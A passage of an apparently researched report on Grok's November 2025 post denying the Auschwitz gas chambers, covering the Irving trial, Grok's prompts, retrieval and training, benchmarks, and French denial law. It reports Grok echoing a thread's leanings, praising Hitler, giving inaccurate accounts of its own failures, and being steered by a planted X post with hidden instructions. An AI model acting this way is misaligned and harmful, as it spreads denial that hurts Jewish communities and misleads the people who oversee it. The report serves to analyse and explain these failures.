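England had no law against Holocaust denial when Irving brought his case, so he could argue whatever he liked about Auschwitz in open court. *Irving V. Lipstadt*, an encyclopedia article, explains that English libel law requires the defendant to prove that a damaging statement is true. Lipstadt and her publisher, Penguin, therefore had to show that Irving had denied the Holocaust and distorted the evidence for it. They called historians as expert witnesses, but no survivors. Irving represented himself and cross-examined the experts, and Gray decided the case without a jury.

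Gray asked what an objective historian would make of the evidence available to Irving, and insisted that it was not for him to determine what had happened under the Nazis. Irving started by claiming that nobody died in a gas chamber at Auschwitz, but conceded during the trial that the SS had gassed people there "on some scale". The remaining dispute was whether the SS had killed hundreds of thousands of people in the gas chambers.

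Gray accepted some of Irving's objections. He agreed that the plans and letters contain little that is explicit, that the photographs of the roof of Crematorium II are hard to interpret, and that some witnesses exaggerated or may have invented things. He also accepted that the need to fumigate clothes might arguably explain the amount of Zyklon B delivered. Van Pelt, however, had calculated that fumigation needed no more than 9,000 kilograms of the 1943 deliveries. This left 3,000 kilograms, more than enough to kill the 250,000 Jews whom the SS are estimated to have gassed that year.

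Those weaknesses did not change the result, because the different kinds of evidence support one another. Tauber's description matches the blueprints, other prisoners' accounts and the drawings David Olère made from memory after the war. Olère had lived in the attic of Crematorium III. Gray found no sign that the witnesses had copied from each other. Anyone who rejects all this evidence must explain why prisoners, SS men and construction papers agree, not just find a fault in one of them.

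As the Leuchter report lost credibility, Irving turned to the roof of the gas chamber in Crematorium II. Witnesses had described openings through which the SS poured Zyklon B into wire-mesh columns, and Irving argued that the ruined roof had no such holes. The argument fails because the roof collapsed when the SS blew up the building, and it is in such poor condition that nobody could tell from Irving's photograph whether it once had openings. The SS may also have filled them in before the demolition. Irving also took up the point only in late 1998, ten years after he began denying the gas chambers, and it concerned only one of them.

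He also argued that the camp's death registers contain no record of gassings. The registers covered only prisoners the camp had formally admitted, and the SS sent most of the people they gassed straight from the trains to their deaths without registering them.

On 11 April 2000 Gray dismissed Irving's claim. He accepted that the camp had needed fumigation facilities, but found ample evidence that it also had gas chambers for killing people. He wrote that "no objective, fair-minded historian would have serious cause to doubt" that they existed and were used to kill hundreds of thousands of Jews. The Court of Appeal refused Irving permission to appeal on 20 July 2001, according to the Irving Trial Archive's *Irving v Penguin Books & Lipstadt*.

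## How Grok could produce such a reply

A few days after the post, Grok gave answers about Auschwitz that appeared accurate, so missing knowledge does not explain the post. xAI has not explained why Grok denied the gas chambers on 17 November, and Paris prosecutors want to examine how the AI works. Outsiders can reconstruct the steps behind a public reply from the instructions xAI has published and its statements about earlier failures, but they can only infer which step went wrong in this case.

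### The thread and the question

*Grok in the Wild*, by Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, covers 41,735 public exchanges with Grok between 15 August and 17 November 2025, the day of the Auschwitz post. Grok answered about 62 per cent of the posts that tagged it. About 3 per cent of the requests were in French. Half of the replies had 20 views or fewer after two days, so the Auschwitz post's million views were highly unusual.

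Earlier posts in a thread can influence Grok's reply, as xAI acknowledged in a July 2025 statement reproduced by the independent AI researcher Simon Willison (2025). The Holocaust denier's post and other users' questions, as well as the false claim in the question itself, may therefore have affected Grok's answer on 17 November.

A chatbot with a strong tendency to agree with its users, which researchers call sycophancy, would have accepted that claim. But some evidence suggests that Grok is not generally sycophantic. Mei and colleagues read about a thousand exchanges closely and saw "little sycophantic behavior". Grok often defended its answers with phrases such as "I stand by the facts", and some users accused X of censoring Grok because it would not entertain their views, often on subjects related to antisemitism.

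*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) studied 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 in which users asked Grok whether something was true. Where Grok gave a clear verdict on a post, it judged 51.4 per cent of the posts true, so it was not simply answering yes. But most of those users seem to have doubted what they had read, whereas the account Grok replied to on 17 November spreads antisemitic claims.

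*Just Asking Questions* (FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2026) tested how leading questions affect chatbots' answers. The researchers put scripted questions about nine conspiracy theories to seven chatbots, including two versions of Grok. "What are chemtrails?" was a neutral question, and "Why are chemtrails so harmful?" was a leading one. Overall, the chatbots countered the theory more often when the question was leading (78 per cent of answers) than when it was neutral (73 per cent). But the researchers started a new chat for each theory, so the results are weak evidence of how a chatbot would answer a question asked in a thread full of Holocaust denial.

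These studies also describe what chatbots usually do, but Grok posts so many replies that even rare failures can happen often. In the autumn of 2025 it posted about 13,000 replies an hour on average, or more than 300,000 a day. If it accepted a false premise of this kind once in 100,000 replies, it would do so about three times a day. At that rate, a sample of 41,735 exchanges could easily contain no example.

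### The instructions

Along with the thread, the model receives a system prompt, the standing instructions from its developer. xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub in May 2025. Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025), a Chinese repost of the 16 May version, lists separate prompts for the chat assistant, a research tool, a function that explains posts on X and the bot that replies when users tag it. A safeguard in the private chat therefore might not apply to public replies.

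The instructions for tagged replies began by calling Grok "extremely skeptical" and warned it against deferring blindly, according to techyes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, a copy of a report by The Verge. Such instructions are useful for questions about recent rumours, but they can favour people who dispute well-documented history. The post's closing complaint about suppression could reflect these instructions, or Grok could simply have learned it from deniers' writings, where such complaints are common.

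In early July 2025 xAI added an instruction for Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were "well substantiated". Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that the company removed it on 8 July, after Grok had praised Hitler. The instruction was back within days, according to *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the instructions for the next version of the model, with a stricter condition that required "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims".

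The condition that claims be well supported offers little protection against this form of denial. Leuchter's argument consists of measurements, and the post likewise relied on plans, ventilation and cyanide residues. A model that cannot distinguish good measurements from bad ones could treat the claim as the kind of well-supported but unpopular statement the instruction invites.

Instructions of this kind make some answers more likely and others less likely, sometimes on subjects their writer never thought of. The model does not follow them to the letter. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models do not "precisely understand their system prompts" and are still just predicting the next word.

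The published prompts also do not show everything Grok receives. Willison noticed that one of the lines xAI blamed for the July failure, about not being afraid to offend people, was missing from the history of its published prompts. He attributed such gaps to xAI updating the public copies by hand. Investigators would need xAI's internal records to learn what instructions the tagged bot had on 17 November.

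### Searching X and the web

Grok can also look things up before it answers. The prompts of May 2025 allowed the chat assistant to search the web and posts on X for current information, and Willison wrote that February that Grok 3, the version then in use on X, apparently searched X for every response. *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset of chatbot conversations, includes 14,415 with Grok, of which 57 per cent cited sources. They cited X 40,624 times and Wikipedia 12,507 times. These were chats rather than tagged replies, so the mix of sources may have been different for the reply of 17 November.

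Retrieval can let a stranger's post determine Grok's answer. In a demonstration Willison describes, someone posted an invented phrase on X with a disguised instruction to write a haiku. When a user then typed the phrase to Grok, it wrote a haiku advertising a product. There is no sign that anyone planted such a post for questions about Auschwitz. Nobody would have needed to, because a search for the gas chambers, disinfection and typhus will tend to find posts that use those words together, and Holocaust deniers write many of them.

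Searching the wider web carries a similar risk. In Jewish Louisville's *You can't always trust AI to detect and counter antisemitism and extremism*, a researcher at the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, describes a chatbot that answered a question about the Holocaust by citing an article that referred to "Jewish financiers". The article dated from January 2026, so the problem continued after Grok's post. The report does not name the chatbot.

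It is unclear from the post whether Grok had retrieved anything. Such vagueness about sources is typical of Grok. Wack and Warren found that 30.4 per cent of its answers named a source or gave a link, while 59.8 per cent referred to unnamed reports or searches. If xAI logs Grok's searches, the log for this reply would show whether the denial came from a page Grok had just fetched or from the model itself.

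### What the model had learned

The language model then writes the reply a fragment at a time, estimating what is likely to come next given the instructions, the thread and any search results. These estimates depend on two rounds of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection of writing. In post-training, developers adjust it to favour the answers they want and avoid harmful ones.

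Pre-training teaches a model which words go together, whether or not the sentences are true. FitzGerald and colleagues give the example of President Kennedy's murder, where phrases such as "grassy knoll" appear both in accounts of the official investigation and in decades of speculation, and a model learns both associations. Post-training can discourage the conspiratorial answer but cannot fully remove what the model learned. The same presumably applies to Zyklon B, typhus and cyanide residues, which appear together both in deniers' pamphlets and in rebuttals, since a rebuttal has to state the false claim to answer it. A question phrased in deniers' terms could therefore make their answer more likely.

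X is part of this collection, since xAI used the network's data to train Grok and to inform its replies, as Mei and colleagues point out. *Chatbot Grok Doesn't Glitch—It Reflects X* (Beacken and Becker, 2025) argues that Grok's antisemitic output that summer reproduced tropes already circulating online, including on X. In June 2025, Musk asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to train Grok on. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) lists some of the replies, including the false claims that second-hand smoke does not exist and that Michelle Obama is a man, but does not report whether xAI used them.

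Unless Grok fetched the claim from elsewhere, its reply probably depended on denial material in its training data. That material does not fully explain the reply, because every large model learns from the internet and most usually reject Holocaust denial. Post-training and the safeguards around the model largely account for the difference.

Those safeguards may be weaker in French. Developers do much of their safety work in English, and a model that has learned to reject a claim in one language may accept it in another. *High-Risk Memories?* (2026) compared older chatbots' answers about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine. Google's Bard added moral judgements to over 80 per cent of its English answers about particular atrocities against Poles, but did so four times less often when the questions were in Russian. FitzGerald and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT dealt with conspiracy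 theories, including some about the Holocaust, better in English than in Ukrainian. Developers are still trying to make refusals consistent across languages, as in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), which includes examples in French.

None of this shows that Grok was less reliable in French than in English. Its worst known failures before November were in English, so the language of the question may not have affected the reply.

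The reply may also have come from a new model. xAI released Grok 4.1 on 17 November 2025, the date of the post, according to the copy of Wikipedia's *Grok (chatbot)* article on Kris Yotam's wiki. A new version can behave differently from the last in ways its developer has not noticed. But xAI has not said which version wrote the post, and the shared date may be a coincidence.

### The check before publication

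A developer can use a second program to read the model's finished reply and block it before it appears if it breaks the rules. The ban on hate speech that xAI announced in July 2025 suggests a check of this kind, but The Decoder noted that the company did not specify what it had changed.

Whatever the check was, it did not stop the post, perhaps partly because of the wording. The passages that LDH and The JC quote discuss ventilation in dry language and contain no insults, threats or praise of the Nazis, so a filter that looks for abusive language would probably miss them. To block the post, the filter would have to recognise that its claim about a building's purpose is a form of Holocaust denial.

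Language models can do this kind of reading, with uneven results. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (2025) tested several openly available models on classifying posts. Google's Gemma models often gave ambiguous answers instead of yes or no, and one of Meta's smaller Llama models frequently refused to classify the text. Guiding that model's reasoning step by step cut its refusals to almost zero. A company using such a filter would have to decide how to handle unclear cases, and nobody has time to review them when a bot replies within seconds. Holding back every doubtful reply would also have stopped some harmless answers about Auschwitz, but that would have done little harm compared with publishing a denial.

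### The failures of May and July 2025

Grok had failed in related ways twice that year, and xAI gave an explanation each time. In mid-May, Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million murdered Jews and wrote that it was "skeptical of these figures without primary evidence", although such evidence is abundant.

During the same days, Grok was bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about baseball and taxes. xAI said on 15 May that an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review. In February, it had blamed an employee's unapproved change after users found an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

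A rogue instruction explains the South African replies well, because Grok kept raising the same subject whatever people asked. It explains the Holocaust answer less well, because Grok was responding to a question about the Holocaust, and an instruction about South Africa would not obviously affect its answer. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (July 2025), from Senator Hickenlooper's office, US lawmakers noted that xAI had linked the comment to the unauthorised change, and asked whether the company had followed a different testing process for its 14 May update. The published instruction to be "extremely skeptical" is closer to the wording of the answer, but could explain it only if the instruction was already in force when Grok replied.

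The July failure was much worse. On 8 July Grok wrote that people with surnames like Steinberg kept turning up in left-wing activism. When asked which historical figure could best deal with supposed hatred of white people, it named Hitler, then described camps as an effective measure. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game character.

xAI published its account of the cause on 12 July. An update to code "upstream" of the bot, meaning code that prepares the model's input, had been active for 16 hours, according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). It contained deprecated code, which is old code that developers intend to retire, and this made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. To find the responsible instructions, xAI ran ablations, tests in which engineers take out one part at a time and see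 whether the fault goes away. They identified three passages:

- Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".

- It should understand the "tone, context and language" of a post and reflect them in its response.

- It should reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging.

xAI concluded that these lines had led Grok to put engagement above its other values in some cases. They had also led it to reinforce whatever leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech, when it should have given a responsible answer or refused.

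Musk's first explanation, on 9 July, was that Grok was too compliant. Maginative reports that three days later, after several hours of trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, he complained that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The foundation model is the underlying language model, but xAI's statement that same day called the fault "independent of the underlying language model".

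Both accounts could be true. The faulty code could have determined what the model received, and the model's training could have led it to respond with praise of Hitler. Outside experts thought the instructions alone could not explain the response. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, objected that a small change to the system prompt does not turn other companies' models into Nazis. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who used to work at Twitter, said that relying on one line of a prompt to keep Grok from Nazi rhetoric would be like attaching an aeroplane's wings with duct tape. He thought a change in training was the likelier cause.

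The July incident is the closest precedent for the November post, because xAI's own tests had shown that Grok could adopt the leanings of a thread, and it seems to have done so again beneath the neo-Nazi's post. By then the company had removed the old code and reworked the system, so either the repair was incomplete or some other fault had a similar effect. The November post also differed in style. It read like a technical reference work, whereas in July Grok imitated the taunts of extremist users, as an instruction to sound human and match their tone might lead it to do.

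Grok's false stories about the Bataclan attacks, which LDH traced to the far right, suggest that far-right material was reaching its answers about French history that month, through either training or retrieval. Grok may also have been agreeing with a user, but that would not explain where it got a detailed false story if the user had not supplied it.

Most plausibly, the thread and the question prompted the denial, the model's training or a search supplied the arguments about ventilation and cyanide, and no later check caught them. Only the failure to catch them is certain. The user's question, as Euronews paraphrases it, was about disinfection and disease and did not mention cyanide residues or taboos. Grok must have got those from somewhere else, so Musk's claim that users manipulate Grok cannot explain the whole post.

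### Why Grok's "glitch" settles nothing

In its German reply, Grok attributed the post to a "glitch" and to "unfiltered training data". This explanation is weak evidence of the cause, because a chatbot explains its earlier output in the same way as it produces any other answer, by writing what is likely to follow the question. Unless someone supplies it with technical records, it has no access to the process that produced the earlier text.

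Grok's account of the July failure shows how inaccurate such explanations can be. On the evening of 8 July, it described its posts as an error from "an earlier model iteration". But Musk did not replace Grok 3 with Grok 4 until the next day, and xAI then traced the fault to code outside the model. Mei and colleagues also observed Grok promising to follow users' accounts, which it cannot do.

Searching the internet does not solve the problem, because a chatbot can find other people's stories about itself. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet, found a viral joke about the July episode and answered "MechaHitler". xAI then instructed it not to trust outside sources about its own identity and behaviour. Grok's phrase about unfiltered training data may have a similar origin. In July, NPR used nearly the same words when it reported Hall's view that language models learn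 from "unfiltered online data".

The phrase could still be right, since training data is one of the more likely causes. But "glitch" suggests a random fault unrelated to anyone's decisions, and a chatbot's reply isn't evidence of that. People at xAI choose the training data, instructions and filters.

xAI published its July apology through Grok's account, which also makes it harder to tell the company's words from the program's. Maginative treated the apology as an official statement, and the apology's details about code and testing support that reading. The German reply answered a user's prompt and contained no such details.

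### Tests of chatbots on antisemitic claims

The largest comparison is the Anti-Defamation League's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026), which summarises more than 25,000 chats with six models between August and October 2025, the months just before the post. The tests covered prejudice against Jews, prejudice against Zionists, and extremist narratives, using survey questions, open-ended prompts, longer conversations, document summaries and image interpretation. People and AI systems assessed whether each model had recognised and countered the harmful idea.

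In one task, researchers asked the models to summarise an article denying the Holocaust and supply talking points supporting it. According to JNS, a Jewish news agency that also reports the overall scores, a model scored well if it refused and explained why, and badly if it complied. Gizmodo's *The CEO of the ADL Said Elon Musk Is the 'Henry Ford* gives the model versions but does not specify one for Grok.

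| Chatbot | Version tested | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Sonnet 4 | 80 |
| ChatGPT | GPT-5 | 57 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 50 |
| Gemini | 2.5 | 49 |
| Llama | 4 | 31 |
| Grok | Not specified | 21 |

Grok came last, but its results varied greatly by task. It answered the survey questions on prejudice against Jews perfectly, Gizmodo reports, but scored zero in five of the 15 tests, which included more open-ended tasks. Grok was similarly inconsistent in November, when it gave sound answers to a journalist's questions and a false one in a denier's thread. A tagged reply is in some ways like the summarising task, on which the models did worst on average, because the chatbot has to work with someone else's text.

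The score of 21 combines all the subjects, so it doesn't measure how often Grok denies the Holocaust. The models were generally better at rejecting Holocaust denial and old antisemitic tropes than at countering extremist narratives. Some people would dispute what ADL counts as prejudice against Zionists. ADL designed its tests to imitate average users rather than people trying to provoke a bad answer, so the results may understate the risk in a thread like the one on 17 November.

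FitzGerald and colleagues tested much older versions. Between 30 October and 16 December 2024, they compared Grok-2 Mini, in both its normal setting and a joking "Fun Mode", with ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo, ChatGPT 4 Mini, Copilot, Gemini Flash 1.5 and Perplexity, which performed best. In its normal setting, Grok often countered a conspiracy theory with facts but then presented the theory and the evidence as if both deserved consideration. Fun Mode did this more, and it also made light of serious subjects and sent users to conspiracy websites.

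Holocaust denial was not among the nine theories, but some of the questions were antisemitic, and the chatbots responded to those with unusual firmness. They responded with particularly strong disapproval to a question suggesting that Jewish elites want white people to die out, and even Fun Mode did not present two sides on the false claim that Israel was involved in the attacks of 11 September 2001. FitzGerald and colleagues suspect that companies build safeguards for the topics most likely to embarrass them, above all racism. If so, a safeguard that responds to openly racist questions could miss a question about disinfection rooms because it mentions no group of people.

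Grok is generally better at checking facts than these results might suggest. Wack and Warren cite a study in which Grok 3's verdicts on 188 posts agreed with a professional fact-checker's 57.9 per cent of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3 per cent of the time. Wack and Warren also compared 355 of Grok's true-or-false verdicts from early 2026 with those of Perplexity's search-based model, which agreed with about four in five. Agreement between two chatbots is weaker evidence than a check by historians, and an average over everyday claims is a poor guide to how Grok answers the rare question from a committed denier.

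None of the comparisons cited here measured how a current version of Grok answers a Holocaust denier's question in French. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* gives two newer versions, Grok 4.1 Fast and Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent, 66 and 60 points out of 100 on a broad index based on the requirements of the EU's AI Act and the case law of the European Court of Human Rights. The index does not measure Holocaust denial. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, lists a still later version, Grok 4.3 Beta, dated 17 April 2026. ADL finished its tests before any of these versions came out and warned that the models might already give different results. Its summary has no separate score for French, and FitzGerald and colleagues leave other languages to future research.

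## The French offence of disputing a crime against humanity

France made Holocaust denial an offence in July 1990, when the Gayssot Act added Article 24 bis to the Press Law of 1881. Despite its name, the Press Law covers all kinds of public speech. The maximum penalty for Holocaust denial is a year in prison and a fine of €45,000.

Parliament had in mind the books and pamphlets that deniers were circulating in the 1980s. Racial insult, defamation and incitement to hatred were already offences, but a 1990 Senate report noted that deniers often worded their claims cautiously enough to avoid prosecution for them. Caroline Yadan, a member of parliament who was steering a bill to amend Article 24 bis, quotes that report in *Rapport sur la proposition de loi visant à lutter contre les formes* (2026) and reviews the case law since. She defends the article throughout.

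The post of 17 November 2025 is worded with similar caution. It contains no insult or call to action, so prosecutors might have struggled to find an offence in it without Article 24 bis.

### What the article covers

The first paragraph of Article 24 bis applies to anyone who publicly disputes the existence of one or more crimes against humanity, as defined in the Nuremberg tribunal's charter of August 1945. The Allies set up the tribunal to try the leaders of Nazi Germany, and its charter lists the murder, extermination, enslavement and deportation of civilians among these crimes.

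The article also requires that the crimes were committed either by members of an organisation that the tribunal declared criminal or by a person whom a French or international court has found guilty of such crimes.

The Cour de cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, interprets this link broadly. In 2020 it ruled on a social media post that called the Vel d'Hiv round-up, the mass arrest of Jews in Paris in July 1942, a minor episode of the deportations. The defendant argued that the French police who carried out the arrests had not been convicted of crimes against humanity. The court held that it was enough that convicted persons or members of a criminal organisation had decided on or organised the crime, even if others carried it out.

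Until 2017 the article applied only to Holocaust denial. Parliament then added a second paragraph covering other genocides, crimes against humanity, enslavement and war crimes for which a French or international court has convicted someone. Since 2021 officials who commit the offence in the course of their duties have faced up to three years in prison and a €75,000 fine. Neither change affects the post, which concerns Auschwitz and came from a private company's chatbot.

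### Doubt, insinuation and "questions"

The word "disputed" (*contesté*) appears nowhere else in the Press Law, so the courts had to work out what it means. According to the *Commentaire, Décision n° 2015-512 QPC* (2016), published by the Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, their interpretation covers outright denial, casting doubt, minimising, disguised claims, insinuation and gross understatement of the number of dead.

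In 1997 the Cour de cassation held that disputing how many people died in a particular camp is not in itself an offence, but that grossly understating the number in bad faith is. Historians who corrected the early Soviet death toll for Auschwitz were therefore not liable under the article.

The courts have also upheld charges against people who accepted that the genocide happened. In 2018 the Cour de cassation held that the far-right politician Jean-Marie Le Pen had grossly played down the crime by calling the gas chambers a "detail" of the history of the war, and that this amounted to disputing it. In 2021 it applied the same approach to remarks that played down the victims' suffering and the conditions in the camps.

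The case closest to Grok's exchange concerns a conversation on live television in October 2019. Another speaker criticized a commentator for once saying that Philippe Pétain, the head of France's wartime Vichy regime, had saved the Jews. The commentator corrected him, specifying French Jews. The other speaker called that a monstrosity and "revisionism", and the commentator replied that it was, once again, reality.

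Two courts acquitted the commentator. The court of appeal understood him to be referring to a milder argument from his books and broadcasts, that the deportations hit French Jews less hard than foreign Jews living in France because of Pétain's actions. The Cour de cassation (2023) quashed the acquittal and sent the case back to the Paris court of appeal. It held that by answering "reality" he had adopted the claim put to him, and that the lower court had not adequately explained why his words should carry the milder meaning.

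Similarly, the user stated the false claim in a question, and Grok answered that the plans "do indeed show" it. A French court can therefore read the question and answer together, and Grok's agreement counts even where the user chose the words. The 2023 ruling would also make it harder to defend the post by citing accurate statements Grok made about the Holocaust on other days. A court that relied on those statements would have to explain why they should have affected how a reader of this thread understood the post.

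### The post against the elements

The underlying crime against humanity is the easiest element of the offence to establish. The post was about the gas chambers at Auschwitz. The SS carried out the killings there, and the Nuremberg tribunal declared the SS a criminal organisation in 1946.

The post also disputes that crime. In the French text that LDH quotes, Grok wrote that the residues were not compatible with repeated homicidal gassings, which is a claim about what happened in the rooms. This rules out a argument that a defence lawyer might base on the first sentence, that the post is only about what the buildings were *designed* for and not how they were used.

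The law covers disputing "one or more" crimes against humanity, so it would not help that the post never denies the Holocaust as a whole. Grok's description of its sources as "controversial" would not help either, because it is at most an expression of doubt, and French courts treat doubt as a form of disputing.

The statement must be public to be an offence. Article 23 of the Press Law lists the means that count, from speeches and posters to any electronic communication to the public, and a reply on X with a million views clearly qualifies. The same words in a private chat with one user probably would not, so the case depends on the fact that Grok replies publicly when users tag it.

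However, the courts look for a will to make the words public. In a 2012 case about spoken remarks, the Cour de cassation held that cameras at a meeting were not enough, and that the speaker must have said the words aloud in circumstances that showed this will. Nobody seems to have decided to publish this Grok reply, but xAI built Grok's account to publish its replies automatically. A court could reasonably find the necessary will in that design, though the 2012 case concerned a human speaker and does not settle the point.

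### Intent when a machine wrote the words

Intent is the difficult element of the offence. Article 24 bis does not mention it, so judges look for it in the content of the statement, particularly in signs of bad faith. Evan Raschel, a law professor whom Yadan quotes, considers the courts "very undemanding" on this point. According to him, the prosecution must prove only that the defendant knew he was publishing a denialist statement, not that he wanted to stir up racism.

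Awareness is easy to prove when the author is human. Someone who types that cyanide traces rule out repeated gassings knows what they have typed, and a court can infer this from the text alone.

That inference fails for the post, because the text is evidence of how Grok works, not of what any person knew. There is no sign that anyone at xAI or X read the reply before it appeared, and Grok posts too many replies for staff to check them all. A French court cannot try a chatbot, so the prosecution has to show that a person had the required awareness, using evidence from outside the post.

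Prosecutors could point out that, after the failures of May and July 2025, xAI's managers knew Grok could publish antisemitic claims. But that is different from knowing that it was publishing a denial of the gas chambers. French criminal law distinguishes intent from carelessness and from deliberately endangering others. It punishes these lesser degrees of fault only where a statute provides for it, and Article 24 bis does not.

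Internal records could narrow this gap. If a manager had released Grok knowing from tests that it regularly denied the gas chambers when asked about disinfection, the manager's state of mind would be much closer to that of an ordinary publisher of denial. An instruction to give such answers would be even stronger evidence of intent. No evidence of either has become public.

Prosecutors could also rely on what people at the companies learned afterwards. The post was still online on the evening of 19 November, after the Auschwitz museum had publicly objected to it. Anyone who had read it by then and had the power to remove it knew that a denialist statement was public. But the offence is publishing the statement, which Grok had done two days earlier. A person's liability for leaving it up depends on whether the law treats them as a publisher, a host or something else.

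The official wording of the charge does not settle these questions. Beccuau (2026), in the Paris public prosecutor's statement of 7 May, describes the offence as "facilitated by" Grok, a phrase that does not appear in Article 24 bis. The wording suggests that prosecutors see Grok as the means by which someone else committed the offence, but the statement does not identify that person or describe what they knew. That person could be the user, since a public question can itself be an insinuation, but the prosecutors have not asked the judges to place any user under formal investigation.

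### What correction and deletion can change

The offence is complete once the words are public, so if the post was an offence, deleting it did not undo that. Grok's later replies also do not change what the French post meant to the people who read it.

The deletion could still be evidence of intent. If an employee removed the post within minutes of first hearing about it, that would suggest the company did not want it online. Messages in which staff discussed the post and decided to leave it up would suggest the opposite. A court could also consider a prompt removal when sentencing.

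Grok's statement that the Holocaust is "indisputable" has much less value for this purpose. A human defendant's retraction may be a sign of remorse or of an honest mistake. Grok's statement came from the same program as the denial, so it isn't evidence of what anyone at xAI believed or intended unless someone at the company wrote or ordered it.

### Time limits and the wording of the charge

Press offences have their own procedure, which protects defendants more than ordinary criminal law does. Prosecutors usually have six years to act on an offence this serious, but only three months for most press offences. Article 65-3 of the Press Law extends the three-month limit to one year for denial and for several racist offences.

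The one-year limitation period runs from the day of publication, so it began on 17 November 2025. Under Article 65, as it appears in Legifrance's *Loi du 29 juillet 1881 sur la liberté de la presse* (2018), an investigative or prosecutorial step restarts the period. For ordinary press offences, a prosecutor's early request for police enquiries restarts it only if the request identifies the remarks and the offence.

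Prosecutors asked for a judicial investigation on 6 May 2026, less than six months after the post, so they did not need to rely on any early request. If the May request was valid, it started a new one-year limitation period, and each further step by the investigating judges starts another. The case therefore did not expire in November 2026.

Article 50 requires prosecutors who request a judicial investigation to specify the remarks, classify them as a particular offence and cite the provisions they want applied. Otherwise, the request is void. Article 53 sets similar requirements for a summons to trial. These rules let defendants know exactly which words they have to answer for. The court then rules on those words, using the surrounding conversation only to interpret them.

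Beccuau's press statement does not quote the post, but it did not have to, because the formal request is a separate document, which prosecutors have not published. If that document describes the post too vaguely, the defence could ask a court to annul the part on denial. A void request would not have interrupted the one-year limitation period. That year has now run out, so prosecutors could start again only if some other valid step had interrupted it in time.

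The post's exact wording matters because a charge based on one of the loose press paraphrases could attribute to Grok a claim that is not in the post. Grok's later defence of the post is a separate statement, so prosecutors must specify it if they want a conviction for it as well.

Since 2021, prosecutors have been able to bring people accused of denial before a court immediately, unless the message was under the control of a publication director, the person legally responsible for a publication's content (Conseil constitutionnel, *Décision n° 2024-1088 QPC*, 2024). This procedure suits cases against a user who typed a comment and can be questioned the same day, but it would be of little use for establishing who knew what inside an American AI company.

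### The free-speech objection

Opponents of the Gayssot Act argued in 1990 that it would create an official truth and endanger historical research. Courts have no special skill in history, and fear of prosecution could discourage honest scholars as well as deniers. A ban also gives deniers a grievance to exploit, as in the claim in Grok's post that the history of the gas chambers survives because of "laws suppressing questioning".

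Robert Faurisson, a French former literature lecturer, took the objection to the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors a global treaty on civil and political rights. French courts had convicted him for calling the gas chambers a myth in a magazine interview, which is nearly the same claim as Grok's. In *Faurisson v France* (1996), the committee found that the conviction did not violate his freedom of expression, because it served to protect the Jewish community from an atmosphere of antisemitism.

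The committee ruled only on Faurisson's conviction, not on the Act itself, and three of its members warned in a separate opinion that the Act's wording was broad enough to catch genuine research. In 2011 the committee went further, stating in a general comment on free expression that laws penalising opinions about historical facts are incompatible with the treaty. General comments do not bind France as a court judgment would, but this one gives critics of Article 24 bis their best support in international law.

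The European Court of Human Rights has been much less sympathetic to deniers. In *Garaudy v France* (2003) it refused to protect the philosopher Roger Garaudy, whom French courts had convicted of disputing crimes against humanity. It relied on Article 17 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which prevents people from using the Convention's freedoms to attack the rights of others. In the passage Yadan quotes, the judges wrote that disputing clearly established facts such as the Holocaust is not historical research. They found that the real purpose of such denial is to rehabilitate the Nazi regime and accuse the victims of falsifying history.

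In *Perinçek v Switzerland* (2015), by contrast, the Court held that Switzerland had violated a Turkish politician's freedom of expression by convicting him for calling the Armenian genocide an "international lie". But it distinguished his case from those about the Holocaust, in which it had always presumed, for reasons of history and context, that denial could amount to a call for hatred. Critics can fairly object that this protects the victims of different genocides unequally, but the judgment leaves Article 24 bis secure in cases about Auschwitz.

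Nobody referred the Gayssot Act to the Conseil constitutionnel before it took effect, and the Cour de cassation at first refused to forward challenges to the Act. The Conseil did not receive one until October 2015, in the case of a defendant who argued that Article 24 bis restricted free expression and treated the victims of different crimes unequally. The Conseil rejected both arguments in *Décision n° 2015-512 QPC* (2016), published on 8 January.

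The court held that a restriction on free expression must be necessary, suitable and proportionate to its aim, and that this one met that test. It reasoned that denying the Nazi crimes incites racism and antisemitism, and that the article punishes only denial, explicit or implicit, and gross minimisation. The article therefore had neither the purpose nor the effect of banning historical debate. On equality, the court reasoned that denying these crimes is racist and antisemitic in itself, so parliament could treat it differently from denying other crimes.

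A year later the same court struck down Parliament's attempt to extend the ban to some crimes that no court had ever ruled on. The judges found that this left people unsure whether they could lawfully discuss events that historians might still be debating. Court findings are thus an important part of the answer to the "official truth" objection. Many courts have made such findings about Auschwitz. Even in England, which has no such ban, the court that heard Irving's case against Lipstadt found the evidence for the gas chambers overwhelming.

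Raschel also replies that, in his experience of the case law, the people prosecuted are cranks who are mostly active online, not researchers. This is reassuring about how prosecutors have used the article so far, but it does not address the fears that a different government might use it differently or that scholars might avoid a subject even if none of them are ever prosecuted.

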